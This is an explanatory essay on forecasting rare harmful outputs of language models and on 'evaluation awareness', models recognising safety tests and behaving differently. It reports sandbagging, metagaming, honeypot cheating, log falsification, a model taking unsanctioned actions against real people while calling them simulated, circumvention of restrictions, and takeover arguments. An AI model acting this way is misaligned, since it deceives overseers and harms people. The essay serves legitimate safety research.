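Simulation can miss rare failures even when requests do not change. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a service with a billion conversations.

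In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures from a few hundred or thousand queries. A language model's replies are partly random, so a query that the model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers estimate the probability, p, that each query gets a harmful answer. Even if no test query has produced one, some will have a higher p than others, and the pattern among the highest values may indicate what to expect from a larger set of queries.

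They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many kinds of distribution the upper tail follows

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Among n queries, about one should exceed the score at which the share is 1/n. Solving for that score gives

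ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and the forecast for the riskiest query is p = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has a p of at least 0.03%, and the riskiest has a p of 1.8%. Between these two points, −ln p halves from 8 to 4. The second column of the table assumes that it keeps halving with each further tenfold increase. The third assumes that it falls by only a quarter each time beyond the tested range.

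| Number of queries | Riskiest query, if the tail keeps its shape | Riskiest query, if the tail bends |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 61% | 18% |

The 1,000 test queries are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which column is right. The true tail could also bend the other way, which would make the forecast too low.

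Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the highest ten, raised the average error to a factor of about 250. The bell curve's forecasts were also too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

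In a more realistic but smaller test, a query succeeded if the reply contained a key piece of the instructions. The researchers sampled many replies to each query and forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. They were right in 75% of cases.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply among all n queries,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one misbehaviour across many queries can be high even if each query is nearly safe, just as a probe's tiny risks of a false alarm add up over a very long prompt. The largest set Jones and colleagues tested had 500,000 queries, drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000. They expect the method to extend to millions or billions of queries but have not shown this.

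### When the tail changes

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only an increase in the number of queries, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for models. Because the forecast relies on the ten riskiest queries, a few new ones that are unusually effective at eliciting misbehaviour could invalidate it, even if the average query stayed the same.

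Small changes in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

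The same team found a way to estimate such small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. They alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely in the original, the original gives harmful answers 0.02% of the time. The method makes it practical to measure the risk of a whole harmful answer instead of one fixed sentence, but it requires access to the model's weights.

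Angell and colleagues used the estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups, and the second group was only about twice as large as the first. The test therefore supports their estimates within one set of requests, but it does not show that they can forecast risk for new kinds of requests or for a much larger number of requests.

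*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for estimating the probability of rare events from a model's replies alone. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten long replies is very long, and one in ten very long replies is extremely long. The probability of an extremely long reply is then 1 in 1,000, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each step. The paper applies the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 prompts.

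Their prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the probabilities varied a lot when they used a different distribution. They therefore advise against treating the results as rates in real use. The probability of a rare event is always specific to a particular set of prompts, and better statistical methods make the estimate more precise without making those prompts more realistic.

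Williams and colleagues suggest adding methods of this kind to deployment simulation, by sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling. This would extend the forecasts to rarer failures among the requests people already make, but they note that it would still miss failures that appear only with new abilities. Jones and colleagues propose continuing to measure the riskiest queries after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. A developer could then notice the tail changing, possibly before the first harmful reply, but only after people had started sending the new queries.

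## Do AI models behave in tests as they do in use?

Replaying past conversations is a good way to predict how a model will behave in use, partly because models seldom recognise the replays as tests. Most safety tests use invented situations, which current models usually do recognise as tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

AI models can behave differently in tests and in use because they can tell the two apart, which makes this an unusual kind of distribution shift. The text a language model reads in a test often contains clues that are missing in real use. By contrast, an infected visitor runs the same fever whether or not the clinic has a thermometer at the door. Companies may have reacted to the inverted yield curve, but they could not behave one way while economists were collecting data and another way afterwards. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its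 diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas models learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

If x stands only for the task, this is concept shift, because the same task leads to different behaviour in tests and in use. If x also includes clues that the model is being tested, it is covariate shift. But every test case may contain such clues, in which case developers can't learn from the tests how the model acts without them.

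A test can also mislead when the model is unaware of being tested, because the tested task may differ from the one it will do in real use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a model that believes it is really designing a company's security systems but will later do a different cybersecurity job.

### How well models recognise tests

In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The models were good at telling the two kinds of transcript apart but poorly calibrated, because they all guessed "test" too often.

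Williams and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-5.2 in their work on deployment simulation. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. A monitor also looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
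| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Across all the ordinary tests, including two not shown here, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts correctly. It relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it got wrong came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It flagged simulated conversations about as often as real ones, which is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic to this model.

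The AIME results show that a model can recognise a test without reasoning much about being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified almost every transcript as a test, but it seldom reasoned about grading while solving the problems.

Training for ability alone can make such reasoning more common. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's training that came before any safety training. On tests for misbehaviour, the share of samples in which the model said it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that part of training included no such tests. A model that works out how a grader will score its answer can earn more reward, so reinforcement learning may favour this habit in general.

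The trend extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation. Considering this possibility is weaker than believing it. The figure also covers only tests, and if the model had the same thought in most real conversations, the thought would not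 help it distinguish tests from real use. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Counting only the suspicions that models voice can also underestimate how often they suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it examined almost never voiced awareness of being tested, so it used activation probes to look for unspoken awareness. It also found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked.

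A fall in voiced suspicion is hard to interpret, as an example from Schoen and Nitishinskaya shows. One of their tests tempts a model to falsify a log. Between the end of the training they studied and o3's release, metagaming on this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to voice its reasoning about graders.

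### A test in which models did worse

Measurements of awareness do not show whether it changes behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares what six models did in a safety test with what they did in similar situations in real use. In the test, "Respecting Warnings", an agent works on a long task and comes across a warning or restriction that it should heed. The real cases came from anonymised sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

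*OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models behave better when they know they are being tested. The models' reasoning described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Even the lowest rate in real cases is far above the 0.018% that Williams and colleagues found in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, perhaps because a sudden warning in the middle of a coding job looks like part of a test.

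Models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, but success depended strongly on what they inferred the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred the opposite purpose, resisting prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent should ignore them. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an injection will therefore ignore the warning, because that is the safe response to an injection.

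These rates alone do not prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because some warnings may be both harder to interpret and easier to ignore. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated did not significantly change the success rate. Naming the correct purpose substantially raised it, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

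This experiment shows that beliefs about a test's purpose can change the result, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between the test and real use those beliefs explain. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately. If the warnings in the test were less clear than real ones, models would do worse in it even if they suspected nothing. The models with the largest gaps also most often named a wrong purpose, which supports the idea that beliefs about purpose contribute to the gap, but six models are a small sample. The experiment with different instructions avoids the matching problem because it uses the same test throughout.

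The test still ranked the models fairly well, although it gave the wrong level. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A forecaster could try to correct the level by adding a typical gap to each score, as with intercept correction. But the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points, so even adding the midpoint of 23.8 would leave an error of up to 13.6 points.

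### Tests in which suspicion improved behaviour

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes other experiments, at Apollo Research, that found the bias people usually fear. Removing a model's awareness that it was being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

In a more recent example, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a "honeypot", a test with a tempting way to cheat. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", the share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

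This may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that telling a model about a test made little difference, because a line about measuring behaviour also hints at the test's purpose, which is easy to guess in a honeypot. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Across all of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have concluded that cheating had fallen by two thirds.

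According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report found that its models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour, and that they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also warns of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, because a low score on a test for dangerous abilities makes it look safer.

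OpenAI saw something similar in a test, reported by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, in which a model learns that a high score will prevent its deployment. The released o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% before its final stages of training, and its rate of metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

A model may therefore behave better in a test because it was trained better or because it is aware of being tested. In an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models later behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that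 AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one that depends on awareness of the test may not.

### Predicting the direction of the bias

Mythos 5 probably behaved worse during the incident because it believed it was in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so the belief may have been partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says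 nothing is real.

Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and a test then brought out behaviour that ordinary requests did not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it agreed to such requests once the researchers told it that someone would grade its work and made the grader visible.

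The direction in which a model's behaviour shifts during tests seems to depend on what it thinks the tester wants and on what its training has rewarded. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* provides evidence for the first factor from another developer's model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that someone was testing its boundaries. A single score for evaluation awareness would not distinguish between these two cases.

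A simple formula shows how misleading a trend can be if nobody knows the direction. Let s be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and m₀ its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₀

In an invented example, an older model suspects a test in 20% of test cases and a newer one in 96%. The models are otherwise identical, and both suspect a test in 5% of real cases. In the middle column, both models misbehave 2% of the time when they suspect a test and 10% when they do not. The last column swaps these two rates.

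| | Suspicion improves behaviour | Suspicion worsens behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Older model in the test | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Newer model in the test | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Either model in real use | 9.6% | 2.4% |

In the middle column, the newer model looks almost four times as safe as the older one, although it is equally dangerous in real use. In the last column it looks much worse, so a developer might hold back a harmless model. The same can happen if models get better or worse at guessing what a test is for. If 20% of attempts moved from the right guess to the opposite one, the score would fall by 7.7 points at the success rates Hsu and Arnesen found, even if nothing else about the model changed.

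Growing awareness also leaves fewer cases for estimating m₀. The newer model is unsuspecting in only 40 of 1,000 test cases, enough to estimate a 10% rate only to within about 9 percentage points either way. If the model suspects a test in some of those 40 cases without saying so, the estimate may also be biased.

Developers can find the direction of the effect for a particular model and test by naming different purposes for the test and comparing the results, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The answer may not hold for the next model, which may guess the purpose differently or respond differently to the same guess. Companies don't always publish such estimates. According to Anthropic's safety report for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that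 the report gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

More realistic tests would reduce the problem whatever its direction. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also considers keeping information about tests out of training data and directly suppressing models' awareness that they are being tested. OpenAI finds that a test that looked real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, so tests have to keep becoming more realistic. Models can detect even a deployment simulation when another model has to imitate the responses of tools, because those responses can be inconsistent.

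The most direct check is to compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do regularly. This works for warnings in coding sessions because they are common and a mistake is usually reversible.

### A situation that nobody can rehearse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are concerned with irreversible mistakes. They expect that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that warning signs in today's systems will not be enough to prevent this.

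Their main example is the submersible *Titan*, which took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, answered doubts about the carbon-fibre hull by saying that its sensors would warn of a failure. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more dives without trouble, but in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

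Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a measurement is of little use without a theory of which readings are dangerous and what to do about them. No such theory exists for how an AI's motives will change as it becomes more intelligent. Other fields of engineering developed their theories by trial and error. Early submarines, for example, often sank. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a serious error with a superintelligent AI would leave no chance to try again.

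The argument also applies to tests, because they can't safely reproduce the decisive situation, in which an AI could actually take control and people could not stop it. A weak system couldn't take control, and putting a strong one in that situation would give it a real opportunity. Developers can stage a fake opportunity, but then they have to assume that the AI won't recognise it as fake. Yudkowsky and Soares note that current models still sometimes mistake tests for reality, but that this is starting to end. A model that recognises a test may hide the worrying behaviour while the tendency behind it remains.

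*Titan* supports only part of this. The sensors registered a change, and OceanGate's director of marine operations warned in 2018 that the hull was unsafe, and the company fired him for it. A more cautious company could have stopped the dives without a full theory of carbon fibre. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose *Titan*, a known disaster, to make their point, so it can't show how often engineers heed such signs in time. The argument about the decisive situation doesn't depend on this example and is much harder to answer.

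Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, gave the best-known reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to succeed at the first critical attempt, but argued that they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can produce deception or reward hacking in weaker models, find out what causes it and test remedies. Christiano also expected AI to greatly speed up research before any system could easily overpower humanity, so people would not have to make that attempt with today's methods. He still thought there was a good chance that AI would disempower humanity.

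If change is gradual, each new model also resembles the one before. Developers can forecast a new model's behaviour before release and check the forecast afterwards, as Williams and colleagues did within the GPT-5 series. But behaviour can still change suddenly when ability grows in small steps. A model that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed may show no sign of this until its chances of success are good enough, even if those chances have risen slowly for years.

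Some direct evidence shows that early failures can be informative. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after it repeatedly got around restrictions, and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Dean Ball of OpenAI called for "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency" in response to such problems. OpenAI's result is a success for the gradual approach, but only for failures that the company had already seen and could survive.

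In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz accepts that learning from failures can work if developers use them to find the underlying problem. If they only patch each symptom, he thinks they are "sitting on a time bomb". Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how this could happen. Developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and then improve the model's scores on them. This may favour models that misbehave only where nobody will notice, in which case the scores would keep improving while the danger remained.

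An AI that wanted to hide its intentions would also have to recognise nearly every test. In the invented example, the newer model fails to suspect a test in 40 of 1,000 test cases. If it misbehaved in 10% of those, it would reveal itself about four times, and a single clear case could be enough to start an investigation. Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake when it treated real people as simulated, which also exposed its behaviour. Models are becoming more aware of being tested, which suggests that such mistakes will become rarer, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are therefore checking other ways of detecting this awareness against the reasoning that models voice, while current models still voice it.
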